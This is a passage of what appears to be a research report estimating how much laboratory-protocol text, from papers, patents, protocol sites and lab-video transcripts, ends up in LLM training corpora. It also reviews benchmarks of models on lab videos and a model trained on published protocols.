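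In 2026 protocols.io also began offering a connector for AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services. *protocols.io Connector Risk*, a listing by the security company PromptArmor, dates the connector's addition to 31 May 2026 and records permission to read and write. A signed-in user can have an agent search all public protocols and the user's own private ones, and create or edit entries. A laboratory could ask the agent to find the student's miniprep protocol and adapt it for 24 samples.

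The connector is consistent with the training ban. An agent that retrieves a protocol can cite the source and use the latest version, and the scientist can open the page to check the answer. A model trained on the same protocol two years earlier might give a spin time that the author has since corrected, with no link to the correction. Retrieval also brings the site visitors and credit, which training does not.

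The two uses can be hard to keep separate. Some developers train on their users' conversations, and a conversation may contain the full text of a protocol that an agent retrieved. The ban covers this training too, but protocols.io could not easily detect it.

### Copies outside the site's control

Common Crawl has archived the web since 2008. Protocols.io opened in 2014, ten years before llms.txt was proposed, so every Common Crawl snapshot from that decade predates the llms.txt ban, and developers can still download all of them. Kandpal and colleagues used snapshots from 2013 to early 2024.

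One openly licensed corpus included websites based on their licences, regardless of their owners' wishes about AI. Its developers searched each page for a mention of CC BY, the similar CC BY-SA or CC0, which gives up copyright entirely. They then checked the thousand domains with the most text by hand and kept the 537 where the licence clearly covered all the writing. A site could be excluded because it had too little text to reach the top thousand, or because it showed its licence only as an image of a badge, which a text search misses. A protocol site could therefore be left out even though its authors had given permission, while an ordinary web corpus took the same pages without checking the licence.

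Protocols are also copied to other servers to preserve them. Teytelman and colleagues describe an arrangement with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, to mirror all public protocols on protocols.io, and plans for a further archive of the kind that journals use. These copies protect scientists from losing their methods if protocols.io closes. But an instruction to crawlers on protocols.io doesn't automatically apply to a copy on another organisation's server, and scientists who reuse an openly licensed protocol may post their own copies.

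### Bio-protocol and PubMed Central

Bio-protocol's articles are free to read, but many have licences that restrict reuse. Its *Open Access Policy* changed in March 2023, when the journal began charging authors a publication fee, and an article's licence now depends on when and how it was submitted. The Common Pile accepts CC BY but rejects licences that limit commercial use, so its rule would admit some of the journal's articles and exclude others.

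| Bio-protocol article | Licence | Eligible for the Common Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Based on a paper in *eLife*, any date | CC BY | Yes |
| Submitted since 1 March 2023, author chose CC BY | CC BY | Yes |
| Submitted since 1 March 2023, author chose CC BY-NC | CC BY-NC | No |
| Other articles submitted before 1 March 2023 | Exclusive licence to Bio-protocol | No |

The journal started in 2011, so the last row probably covers most of its archive. The balance of licences among newer articles is hard to guess. Bio-protocol advises authors who can choose their licence that CC BY-NC gives them more control over commercial reuse, but choosing it excludes their protocols from the Common Pile. Many research funders require CC BY, which keeps protocols eligible.

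The website's rules are stricter than either licence. Bio-protocol's *Terms of Service* prohibit crawlers, scrapers and any systematic retrieval of content, and allow individuals to download articles only for personal, non-commercial purposes. These restrictions are hard to reconcile with CC BY, which lets a company copy and sell an article as long as it gives credit. The terms describe articles as belonging to Bio-protocol or exclusively licensed to it, so they may be left over from before 2023.

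A developer can avoid the contradiction by getting the article somewhere else. Bio-protocol advertises that it is listed in PubMed Central, the free archive of biomedical papers run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Someone who downloads a CC BY protocol from there doesn't visit the journal's site or agree to its terms.

Developers have used this route before. Gao and colleagues included PubMed Central's full texts in The Pile, hoping to make models more useful in medicine. Kandpal and colleagues collected about 4.1 million papers from PubMed Central, keeping those whose records showed CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0. Because they selected papers by licence and not by journal, they would collect eligible protocols along with ordinary research papers, even without setting out to.

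### Journals behind a paywall

Nature Protocols, Current Protocols, Methods in Molecular Biology and Cold Spring Harbor Protocols restrict much of their content to subscribers. A crawler without a subscription typically gets the title, the abstract and perhaps a list of references, which show that a method exists but not how to carry it out. Authors can often pay to make an individual article open, and STAR Protocols is entirely open, so access depends more on the article than on the type of journal.

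Some subscription articles are also free to read as manuscripts in PubMed Central. The NIH has required scientists it funds to put their papers there since 2008, according to Gao and colleagues. Free access doesn't make a manuscript openly licensed. A developer relying on fair use might train on one without an open licence, but the Common Pile would leave it out.

Springer Nature publishes Nature Protocols, which is mostly paywalled, and also ran Protocol Exchange, where authors posted unreviewed methods under Creative Commons licences. The publisher encouraged scientists with papers in its Nature journals to post there. A developer who accepts only open licences can therefore use many of the unreviewed protocols but few of the reviewed articles, which include troubleshooting tables.

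Large companies can also pay for access. Wiley, the publisher of Current Protocols, has sold AI developers access to some of its academic content, and a similar agreement could supply complete methods articles in clean files, without a crawler. Developers of open corpora can't do the same, because a publisher that sells its archive has little reason to let the buyer give it away. Their corpora may include the student's miniprep entry but lack the manual chapter that reminds beginners to add ethanol to the wash.

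## Laboratory videos and their transcripts

A beginner with a complete written protocol for the miniprep still has to judge how roughly to turn the tube after adding the second solution, because a warning to mix "gently" doesn't specify a limit. They can see by watching a colleague that each turn takes about a second and that the cloudy liquid becomes clear and thick.

Biologists film procedures to show details that written instructions can leave ambiguous. *LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including where the equipment goes, how tools touch objects and what a sample looks like between steps. Beginners seem to find video useful, since both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube their most helpful resource. But video can't convey how things feel, such as how much a sticky pellet resists the pipette.

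### JoVE

The Journal of Visualized Experiments (JoVE) is a peer-reviewed journal that publishes methods as videos with detailed written protocols. A JoVE catalogue page listed 16,285 videos in November 2024. According to its 2026 brochure, JoVE adds more than 1,000 a year, so the total is probably above 18,000 by now. JoVE has 13 sections. Its biology section had 2,996 videos in May 2025, but other sections, such as genetics and immunology, also cover biology.

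JoVE began as an open-access journal and switched to subscriptions in 2009, according to Wikiwand, which republishes Wikipedia articles. Authors pay $2,400 to have a video produced and another $1,800 to make the article open to everyone, but the open version still leaves out the professionally made film. A developer may therefore be able to collect the written protocol but not the narration. The protocol is usually more useful for a text corpus, because a reader would look there for the full list of materials and quantities.

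The narration would not add much text anyway. *ExpVid* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models understand laboratory videos, uses 390 videos selected from about 15,000 JoVE research videos. The transcripts of those 390 average 1,026 words for about eight minutes of film. If the others are similar, the narration of all 16,285 videos comes to about 17 million words, or 22 million tokens.

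### Laboratory videos on YouTube

YouTube has a much wider mix of laboratory videos. Kit manufacturers demonstrate their products, university teachers film practical classes, and individual scientists record their bench work. Anyone can watch without a subscription, but no reviewer has checked the methods. Manufacturers have a strong reason to show their kits being used correctly, while a student may film a habit that nobody in the laboratory has questioned.

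Fu and colleagues took laboratory clips from YouTube, the Chinese site Bilibili and two research collections, one of them ExpVid. They screened the videos by hand and kept those that showed a real, complete procedure in good light, with the hands and equipment in view. They rejected videos that showed unsafe work or lacked the necessary protective measures. A developer who collects transcripts in bulk can't apply most of these checks, because a transcript doesn't show whether the equipment was in view or the scientist was wearing gloves.

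### What speech recognition keeps and loses

A developer has to transcribe a video's speech before adding it to a text corpus. Programs such as OpenAI's Whisper work from the audio alone, so they capture the narration but miss the label on a bottle, the number on a centrifuge's display and any captions on the screen. A laboratory film with music and captions but no speech produces almost no transcript.

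The transcript of a carefully scripted video can supply numbers that the picture lacks. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote test questions about 241 JoVE videos for *SciVideoBench* and wanted every question to be answerable from the picture. When the narrator gave a detail that the camera never showed, such as a mass or a temperature, they printed it onto the frames.

Speech recognition also makes mistakes, especially with technical words. A program might transcribe the strain name DH5α as "the age five alpha", though a model could probably work out the correct name from other documents. It might also write "millilitres" for "microlitres", a thousandfold error that is easy to notice because 250 millilitres won't fit in a small tube. Transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty" is worse, because both numbers are plausible volumes of water for releasing the DNA.

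The quality of a transcript depends partly on how it was made. Pleias' *YouTube Commons and EUVoxCommons*, the documentation for a large collection of YouTube speech, describes YouTube's own transcripts as "frequently faulty". Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, consider Whisper's transcripts better than YouTube's automatic ones. Both judgements come from people who build such datasets, and neither includes an error rate for reagent names or quantities.

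### The same extraction on film

Suppose a university teacher films the miniprep for a practical class. While adding the second solution, the teacher says, "Two-fifty of this one, then turn it over a few times, like that. No harder. See how it's gone clear and stringy?" Later, between two spins, the teacher empties the liquid collected under the column without mentioning it.

| Item | Video | Transcript |
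|---|---|---|
| Materials | Strain named aloud, kit and bottle labels in view | Strain, possibly misspelt, and "the kit" |
| Quantities | Spoken, and visible on the pipette | Most numbers, some without units |
| Conditions | Spin speed on the centrifuge's display | "Full speed" |
| Order | Every step | Every step except emptying the tube |
| Timing | Length of each spin, but the editor cut the waits | Length of each spin |
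| Checks of success | Appearance of the liquid, final DNA reading | "Clear and stringy" |
| Troubleshooting | Warning against shaking, with a demonstration | "No harder" |

The transcript is far more useful than a methods section that only names a kit. It covers materials and quantities less well than the student's protocols.io entry, but it covers checks of success better, because people tend to comment on what they see while they work. A beginner who reads "clear and stringy" at least knows what to look for. But "like that" refers to a movement the transcript doesn't record, and nothing in the text suggests that a step is missing. If the beginner never empties the tube, the used liquid can rise and touch the column, leaving salt or ethanol in the DNA.

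A scripted film in the style of JoVE would probably include exact volumes and fewer spontaneous warnings than an unscripted recording. Its written protocol would also supply whatever the narrator left out.

Another model could recover the silent steps by describing what the video shows. *ExpStar* (2025) presents a model that generates commentary on videos of scientific experiments, along with a dataset for the task. Such commentary might mention that the tube was emptied. But it might also describe what people normally do at that point instead of what this teacher did, and someone reading only the text couldn't tell which.

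### Transcripts in open corpora

For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 1.1 million openly licensed YouTube videos from just over 2,000 channels, totaling over 470,000 hours. Filtering left 998,104 transcripts with about 4.7 billion tokens. They didn't apply the filter for improbable words that they used on patents, so a transcript full of buffer names was less likely to be removed than a patent full of them. But they chose videos with a lot of speech and removed very short transcripts, which would exclude most silent bench films.

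The Common Pile team picked the channels by hand because they couldn't trust the licence labels on YouTube. Anyone who uploads a video can mark it CC BY, even if it belongs to someone else. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering. Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, a research group that helped build the Common Pile, lists examples in *Building Public Data for LLMs*, including clips from *Breaking Bad* and full episodes of the anime series *Sailor Moon*. The team looked for professional, government and academic channels that upload original work, and checked that they were official, partly through their email domains. They dropped any channel where a spot check found a problem video.

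For the same reason, Kandpal and colleagues left out YouTube Commons, a larger set from the French company Pleias. Pleias collected transcripts of videos with a CC BY label and, according to Baack and colleagues, didn't exclude any because of their contents. The set has nearly 45 billion words in 22.7 million transcripts, according to the documentation of Oumi, a software toolkit for training models. But these come from about 3.2 million videos, so each video has around seven transcripts on average, most of them machine translations. The original speech is probably about six billion words, less than twice as much speech as the Common Pile has.

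Pleias is rebuilding the set with audio and better transcripts. It plans to include 4.4 million videos totaling 1.09 million hours, but in August 2026 only 287,273 of those hours were ready to download.

Neither Kandpal and colleagues nor Pleias gives the fraction of videos that show laboratory work. The Common Pile's genres include lectures, tutorials, reviews and vlogs. If one video in a thousand showed a laboratory procedure, the corpus would have about 1,000 such transcripts, but the true number could be much higher or lower. Academic channels probably publish many more lectures about plasmids than demonstrations of how to extract them. A manufacturer's miniprep film would be missing unless the company had chosen CC BY over YouTube's standard licence.

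A developer could measure the fraction by having a language model read the transcripts. Xu and colleagues did something similar with JoVE, using DeepSeek-R1 to score each transcript on five criteria. These included whether the transcript covered a whole experiment and whether it focused on the procedure rather than background.

### Models that watch the film

Many recent models accept images as well as text, so a developer can give them the video itself, usually as a series of still frames. If the models can interpret the frames correctly, the information lost in transcription matters less.

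ExpVid has 7,800 questions about its 390 videos. The easiest require a model to identify a tool, material, quantity or action in a clip of a few seconds. Harder ones involve putting steps in order, finding a missing step or predicting the next one, and the hardest are about the purpose and conclusions of the whole experiment. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models, and also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash many of the questions without any video frames. The table shows the percentage Gemini answered correctly.

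| Task | Without frames | With frames |
|---|---|---|
| Put steps in order | 79.6 | 86.0 |
| Recognise an action | 63.4 | 72.6 |
| Recognise a quantity | 52.4 | 65.2 |
| Recognise a material | 33.0 | 50.1 |
| Recognise a tool | 21.4 | 52.6 |
| Predict the next step | 5.8 | 40.2 |
| Find the missing step | 16.1 | 24.1 |

The model could usually work out the order of the steps without the video frames, presumably because it had learned from text how experiments normally go. The frames helped most with questions about a particular experiment, such as which tool the scientist was holding or what came next.

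GPT-5 did best on the questions about procedures, averaging 57.5%, while fifteen undergraduates with no training in biomedicine averaged 42.1%. But the students found the missing step 45.6% of the time, and no model did better than 27.2%. Finding missing steps is the skill a beginner would most want from an assistant watching the bench. Xu and colleagues noticed that when Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned at length before answering, it sometimes described the most logical workflow instead of what the video showed. Such a model could miss that a student had skipped a wash, because a wash would normally come at that point.

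SciVideoBench has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.3% correctly from the video. The best model without the video scored 18.9%, and graduate students scored 17.4%. The 64.3% and 18.9% scores come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure what vision adds. Deng and colleagues also printed numbers onto the frames, which made part of the test a reading task. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

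The results weaken the view that a model can't learn what a video shows, though that view still holds for a model trained only on transcripts. For models that receive the picture, both tests leave out much of the knowledge that is hardest to write down. Xu and colleagues took the tools, materials and actions for their questions from the narration, then had experts confirm that they were visible, so the correct answers are things somebody had already put into words. Questions rarely cover the speed of a wrist movement. The model may not even receive that information, since Deng and colleagues gave Gemini one frame per second. If the scientist turns the tube over once a second, every frame could show it the same way up.

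LabInstruct tests whether models can demonstrate a movement. Fu and colleagues gave eight video generators a written instruction and a photograph of a real workspace, and asked for a video of someone carrying out the instruction. The benchmark has 204 tasks of up to ten actions each. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that accepts images, judged each video against a checklist for its task. A video that fails two or more critical items gets an overall score of zero.

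On the longer tasks, the generator Wan 3.0 scored 95.7 out of 100 for keeping objects consistent and 93.7 for physical plausibility, but only 67.4 for performing the right actions in the right order. The best overall score across all tasks was 46.3, by MiniMax H3. These scores don't measure how well language models can describe laboratory methods, because a video generator may fail to show a movement that a language model could describe correctly. But they suggest that beginners should be careful with generated demonstrations. A generated video of a miniprep could look realistic and still leave out the second wash.

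## What share of a corpus's biological methods these sources supply

Nobody appears to have published a count of the biological methods in a training corpus. Corpus builders report how many tokens each source supplies, but the patent totals include mechanical inventions as well as biological ones, and most of a biology paper is results and discussion. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much of the procedural text comes from papers, patents, protocols or videos, using those totals and much rougher figures for the fraction of each source that describes biological methods.

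The closest measurement comes from *Pre-train or Annotate?* (2021), in which Bai, Ritter and Xu compared the cost of training a model on text from a specialised field with the cost of paying people to label examples. To collect a large supply of procedural text, they ran a classifier over the Materials and Methods sections of about 680,000 PubMed articles and kept the paragraphs in which at least 40% of the clauses described a method. They used another program to pick out chemical syntheses from about 303,000 American and European patents.

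The patents yielded 0.61 billion words of procedure, nearly twice the articles' 0.32 billion, from fewer than half as many documents. However, the patent text describes how to make chemicals, not how to grow cells. The patents also seem to be only those in which the program found a synthesis, a small minority of the millions granted over the period. The result shows that patents can be dense with procedure, but it can't be used to estimate what share of a corpus's biological methods they supply.

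### The formula

The amount of procedural biology that a source contributes to training is the product of four numbers:

procedural biology = tokens × biology fraction × procedural fraction × repeats

The token counts give each source's size after filtering. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues seem to have calculated them by dividing each source's size in bytes by four. Text full of chemical names and catalogue numbers usually has more than one token per four bytes, so the counts may be slightly low for laboratory methods.

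The biology fraction is the share of those tokens that concerns biology. Field-of-study labels give a rough estimate for papers, and classification codes do the same for patents. Videos have no equally good labels, so a person or a model would have to classify a sample of transcripts.

The procedural fraction is the share of the biological text that describes how to do an experiment. A developer could measure it by having people label a sample of paragraphs and training a classifier on the labels. Bai and colleagues inspected the paragraphs their classifier had kept and judged 92% to be experimental instructions. The classifier scored only about 73 out of 100 on a labelled test set, so it probably missed other paragraphs of instructions. This definition of procedure is broad enough that it can include a paragraph that names a kit but gives no steps.

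Repeats are the number of times the model trains on the source. The number can be below one. For example, a model trained on the Common Pile trains on only a quarter of its patent text. A developer can repeat selected passages instead of a whole source. Bai and colleagues included their procedural paragraphs six times alongside the full articles and patents, so that procedures made up at least half of the training text.

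### Values for the Common Pile

The largest source in the Common Pile's training mix is peS2o, a collection of openly licensed research papers from every field. It supplies 273.9 billion of the mix's trillion tokens because Kandpal and colleagues repeated it six times. The totals in the table below include the repeats, so only the two fractions are missing.

In peS2o, about 1.52 million of the 6.25 million papers (24%) are labeled "biology", and 39% are labeled "medicine". A paper can have several labels, and the average is about 1.5, so the share with at least one of these two is between 39% and 63%, depending on the overlap. Some medical papers describe laboratory work, but many report on patients, and the biology label also covers bird surveys and computer models. A biology fraction of 24% is a reasonable middle value, with 15% as a low value and 40% as a high one.

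File sizes give an estimate of the procedural fraction of papers. Bai and colleagues extracted 2.0 GB of procedure from their 680,000 articles. An average PubMed Central article in the Common Pile is about 38 kilobytes, so 680,000 articles would total about 26 GB, and procedure would make up 8% of that. The same calculation for their patents gives 3.9 GB out of about 12 GB, or 33%. As a check, the two estimated totals add up to 38 GB, the size Bai and colleagues report for the full texts.

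This estimate uses a separate biology fraction for PubMed Central. Only about 27% of the 2.5 million articles that Bai and colleagues downloaded had a Materials and Methods section. Many of the others were presumably clinical studies, reviews or papers with a different heading, so 27% is the low value and 50% is the middle one.

For patents, the middle case uses the 6% suggested earlier for biotechnology and pharmaceuticals together. The procedural fraction of these patents is probably lower than the 33% figure for chemical patents, because biotechnology patents contain long lists of alternatives, so 33% is the high value and 15% the middle one. The fractions for videos are guesses, and their middle values amount to one token in a thousand.

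| Source | Tokens in the mix | Biology fraction (low, middle, high) | Procedural fraction (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in peS2o | 273.9 billion | 15%, 24%, 40% | 3%, 8%, 15% |
| PubMed Central | 36.8 billion | 27%, 50%, 70% | 3%, 8%, 15% |
| Patents | 41.3 billion | 3%, 6%, 10% | 5%, 15%, 33% |
| Video transcripts | 4.7 billion | 1%, 2%, 5% | 1%, 5%, 20% |

The Common Pile has no separate source of dedicated protocols, although some will have entered through PubMed Central or the web. To compare protocols with the other sources, suppose a developer added the public entries on protocols.io and the articles in Bio-protocol. Their total size would be roughly the number of documents times their typical length.

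Average protocol length varies between samples. The selected protocols that O'Donoghue and colleagues used averaged 641 tokens. *Process-Level Representation of Scientific Protocols with Interactive Annotation* (2021) describes 279 wet-lab protocols totaling about 54,000 words, or about 194 words (roughly 250 tokens) each.

The low case counts the roughly 15,000 entries that Yi and colleagues collected from a public mirror of protocols.io, at 250 tokens each, and leaves out Bio-protocol, for just under 4 million tokens. The middle case counts 23,000 protocols.io entries at 641 tokens each and 5,000 Bio-protocol articles at an assumed 4,000, for 35 million. The high case counts 27,000 entries at 1,000 tokens each and the same 5,000 articles at 8,000, for 67 million. All three cases assume six passes over the text, as Kandpal and colleagues did for their small sources.

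### Low, middle and high estimates

The table shows the results in billions of tokens. The last column uses the middle fractions but counts each source once, to show how much text was available before weighting.

| Source | Low | Middle | High | Middle, one pass each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in peS2o | 1.2 | 5.3 | 16.4 | 0.9 |
| PubMed Central | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Patents | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
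| Dedicated protocols, if added | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.035 |
| Video transcripts | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1.6 | 7.3 | 22.1 | 3.9 |

In the middle case, these sources supply 7.3 billion tokens of procedural biology, about 0.7% of a trillion-token training run. Ordinary papers account for 92% of those tokens, patents for 5%, dedicated protocols for 3% and video transcripts for less than 0.1%. These percentages leave out textbooks, question-and-answer sites and general web pages, which must also contain some methods. The low case uses the low end of every estimate for a source and the high case uses the high end, so the true figure probably lies well between them.

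Papers supply the most biological methods text under any plausible set of fractions, as long as the developer keeps the Common Pile's weights. If 20% of the patent text were biology, the upper limit from Freilich's count, and a third of that were procedure, patents would supply 2.7 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion from papers in the middle case. Patents would supply more than papers only if the paper fractions were also near their lowest values.

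The weights matter more than the fractions, however. PeS2o has less than a third as much text as the filtered patents and supplies more procedural biology only because of the weights. With one pass over every source, patents would supply about as much procedural biology as PubMed Central and more than peS2o. Patents' share of the total would rise from 5% to 38%, though the two collections of papers would still supply 61% together. With the high fractions for patents and the middle ones for papers, patents would lead.

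Which source ranks second is also uncertain. In the middle case, dedicated protocols reach more than half the patent figure with six passes but only a tenth of it with one, and with six passes they exceed it in some combinations. A developer who considered protocols especially valuable could therefore move them ahead of patents by repeating them more often, though the added text would all come from the same 28,000 documents.

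A licence from a publisher would increase the share from dedicated protocols more. At an assumed 6,000 tokens each, the 65,000 protocols and methods in Springer Nature's books and journals would contain about 390 million tokens, eleven times as many as the open protocols in the middle case. Training on them six times would bring the total to 2.3 billion tokens, more than patents and PubMed Central combined. Dedicated protocols are a tiny part of an open corpus partly because most of the long ones are behind a paywall.

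### How-to text on the web

ArXiv, PubMed Central and peS2o together make up about a third of the Common Pile's training mix, an unusually large share for research. Most corpora consist mainly of web pages, where how-to text is fairly common but laboratory biology is rare.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained two small classifiers to sort web pages, one into 24 topics and the other into 24 formats, and ran both on 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. Tutorials made up 3.6% of the tokens and academic writing 2.7%, compared with 22.9% for personal blogs and 11.5% for product pages. The science and technology topic, which includes biology, engineering and mathematics, made up 4.1%.

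The tutorial figure covers only some of the documents that could describe a miniprep. The student's protocols.io entry would probably count as a tutorial, but a research paper would count as academic writing and a lecture as an audio transcript. A kit manufacturer's handbook might count as customer support, because Wettig and colleagues include guides to a site's own products in that category. Patents have no category of their own.

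In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to find ordered procedures in web pages and turn each into a goal, a list of resources and a series of steps. They obtained 351,162 procedures by running the full process on 980,000 tutorial pages, and tested only the early stages on other formats.

| Page format | Pages with a procedure | Pages left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
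| Tutorial or how-to guide | 87% | 24% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 49% | 18% |
| Knowledge article | 35% | 17% |
| Personal blog | 34% | 14% |
| Nonfiction writing | 34% | 14% |
| Academic writing | 29% | 16% |

Blogs may contain more procedures than tutorials do because blogs are so common. If a third of blog text is on pages with a procedure, those pages make up about 8% of the web corpus, compared with 3% for tutorials. This calculation is rough because the extraction rates are based on pages and the format shares on tokens. A page with a procedure can also consist mostly of other text, so the 29% extraction rate for academic writing is compatible with 8% of its text being procedural.

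Chang and colleagues' filters could remove many laboratory methods, because they exclude procedures that have fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps or that depend on a particular brand. A miniprep written around one manufacturer's kit could be excluded for its brand, and a week-long protocol could easily have more than 15 steps. Neither trait makes a method less useful to a model, so the last column is a poor guide to how much biology a corpus contains.

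The list of websites gives some idea of how rare laboratory protocols are. OpenWetWare, a wiki where biologists share protocols, ranked sixth among science, mathematics and technology sites, with 167 procedures. The top site, education.com, had 361, and most of the others in the top ten were for schools, students or hobbyists. If the 351,162 procedures were spread evenly over the 14 topics, each topic would have about 25,000, and OpenWetWare would account for 0.7% of its topic. Protocols.io was not in the top ten, where the lowest-ranked site had 92 procedures.

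### The estimate for a mostly web-crawled corpus

The figures from Wettig and colleagues allow the same estimate for a trillion tokens of web text. They found topic and format to be nearly independent, with a score of about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two labels carry the same information. Multiplying the shares for tutorials and science therefore gives 0.15%, or 1.5 billion tokens of science and technology tutorials. If a fifth of that text concerns biology and half of the biological text consists of steps, the yield is 0.15 billion tokens. Much of it would be classroom experiments, such as extracting DNA from a strawberry.

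Academic writing supplies 27 billion tokens. At the fractions used for peS2o, 0.5 billion of those would be procedural biology. This may be too high, because the format includes abstracts and literature reviews, which rarely explain how to do an experiment. Patents, at the share estimated for C4, would add about 0.07 billion tokens, and dedicated protocols would add no more than 0.035 billion in a single pass.

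| Source | Common Pile mix, per trillion tokens | Web text, per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 6.7 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Patents | 0.37 billion | 0.07 billion |
| Dedicated protocols | 0.21 billion, if added | Up to 0.035 billion |
| Science tutorials | Not estimated | 0.15 billion |

The web corpus is therefore about a tenth as rich in biological methods, at roughly 0.08% of its tokens. Papers remain the largest source, but how-to pages supply more than patents here. A developer could put patents back ahead of how-to pages by adding them in bulk, since the Common Pile's 17 million filtered patent documents would supply 1.5 billion tokens of procedural biology in one pass.

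Many developers add papers to a web crawl. *OLMo* (2024) describes Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens, of which 57 billion, or about 2%, come from papers in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. With the middle fractions, those papers would contain 1.1 billion tokens of procedural biology. The 38.8 million documents average only 7 kilobytes, compared with 30 for those in peS2o, so most of them must be abstracts and the actual figure is probably somewhat lower.

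A large enough web corpus can still contain more biological methods in total. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) presents a dataset of 24 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. At the same rate, it would hold about 18 billion tokens of procedural biology, more than twice the middle estimate for the Common Pile mix. But once a crawler has collected every public entry of dedicated protocols, further crawling mainly finds more copies, so their share keeps falling as the corpus grows.

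Quality filters have the opposite effect. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that keeps pages with educational value, raised science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8% of the text that Wettig and colleagues studied. Academic writing rose from 2.7% to 9.7%, and tutorials from 3.6% to 6.7%. If topic and format remained independent, science tutorials would rise from 0.15% to about 1% of the corpus. Another popular filter, DCLM-fasttext, also favoured all three categories, but less strongly.

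Developers can also choose the mix of topics and formats directly, and their choice depends on which test they want the model to do well on. Wettig and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on different mixtures to predict the best one. For MMLU, a set of exam questions, the recommended share of science and technology was 26.3%, and academic writing rose to 16.8%. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, tutorials rose to 20.2% but science and technology fell to 2.3%. The HellaSwag mixture would contain many instructions, but mostly for cooking, repairs and hobbies.

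A mixture aimed at both tests had targets of about 25% science and 20% tutorials. If the two are chosen independently, science tutorials should make up 5% of the 29 billion tokens selected for training, or 1.5 billion. But the 200-billion-token corpus contained only about 0.3 billion. When a combination ran short, Wettig and colleagues used all of it and took more of the others. A laboratory protocol labeled as a science tutorial would therefore almost certainly have been included.

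Measuring this share directly in web data should now take fairly little work. Every document in *Essential-Web v1.0* has labels that include its subject, page type and kind of knowledge. Its developers used the subject labels to calculate that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, and they say that a query for a chemistry corpus takes less than 15 minutes to write. A similar query could find biology pages with procedural knowledge, and a person could check a sample of the results. But the labels apply to whole documents, so someone would still have to separate the methods in a paper from the rest of its text.

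### Volume against completeness

A source can supply many tokens but few usable methods. Suppose 100,000 papers each contain a 30-token sentence saying that the researchers purified plasmids with a commercial kit. Those sentences total three million tokens, as many as about 4,700 protocols of the length O'Donoghue and colleagues found, but they cover only one item on the detail checklist. A model would learn more about how to do a miniprep from one copy of the student's protocols.io entry than from all 100,000 sentences.

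Repetition inflates the patent figures too, because deduplication removes only the closest copies of a shared description. Bai and colleagues took care not to count American applications and the resulting patents twice for the years when both were available. But they combined American and European patents, so an invention filed in both places could still appear twice.

Papers have a similar problem, because the same article can be in both peS2o and PubMed Central. The two collections used different software to extract the text, so deduplication could keep both versions if their tables, references or headings differ. With the Common Pile's weights, a model would then train on that article's methods seven times.

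Rare methods deserve more weight than a token count gives them. Removing a thousand descriptions of the miniprep would make little difference to a corpus that contains many thousands more, but removing the only document that explains how to grow an unusual moss could take away everything the model would have learned about the procedure. Bio-protocol's policy of avoiding methods that protocol journals have already published makes its articles more likely to be the only description of a method in a corpus. Patents can also be the only description, since an applicant has to describe something new.

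Methods paragraphs and protocols of similar length can differ in completeness. The methods paragraphs that Bai and colleagues extracted averaged about 180 words, nearly as long as the 194-word protocols in *Process-Level Representation of Scientific Protocols with Interactive Annotation*. But each of those protocols covers a single procedure, in about 13 short sentences. A methods paragraph of the same length may describe growing the cells, extracting the DNA and sequencing it, and give a citation instead of explaining the difficult part.

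A better measure might be the number of methods that cover at least five of the seven checklist items. If half of the 28,000 open protocols did, they would provide 14,000 fairly complete methods. Papers could provide as many even if few of their methods paragraphs were that complete. At the rate Bai and colleagues found, the 1.5 million biology papers in peS2o would have about 3.9 million methods paragraphs, and one in 280 would be enough to match the protocols.

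It is hard to say whether papers reach that rate. The cancer project's score of zero out of 193 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and its standard was stricter than requiring five of seven items. Papers could therefore supply a larger number of complete methods, even though a randomly chosen protocol is far more likely to be complete than a randomly chosen methods section.

Checking this would take a fairly large sample. If one methods paragraph in 280 were complete, a sample of 1,000 would contain only three or four complete ones, too few for a reliable estimate. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 36. A language model could score that many paragraphs against the checklist in a few hours, and a biologist could then review those that passed and some that failed.

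## What models learn from protocol text

A model can train on billions of tokens of laboratory methods without gaining much usable skill. It might write a plausible miniprep protocol with the wrong volumes, or give correct steps that a beginner still can't carry out. Researchers have trained models on protocols, given them written tests, and had novices do laboratory work with a model's help.

### Training on published protocols

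For *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 protocols from Nature Protocols, Bio-protocol and protocols.io. They removed near-duplicates, supplementary files, and protocols that were very long or had many figures and tables, and kept about 12,000 for a training set called SciRecipe. This filtering probably excluded some of the most complete methods, such as long Nature Protocols articles with troubleshooting tables.

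GPT-5 Chat then turned the protocols into eight types of exercise, such as planning an experiment, changing its scale or explaining a failure. A second model and several doctoral students checked the exercises.

The researchers used this material to train Thoth, starting from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Thoth first trained on plain protocol text, then on exercises with worked answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers, and training strengthened the ones that earned a high reward. Each answer had to list its steps in a fixed format, giving an action, the objects involved and the parameters (such as volume or temperature), before writing them out as ordinary instructions. An answer earned nothing if the list and the instructions disagreed. Otherwise, the reward was the product of two scores:

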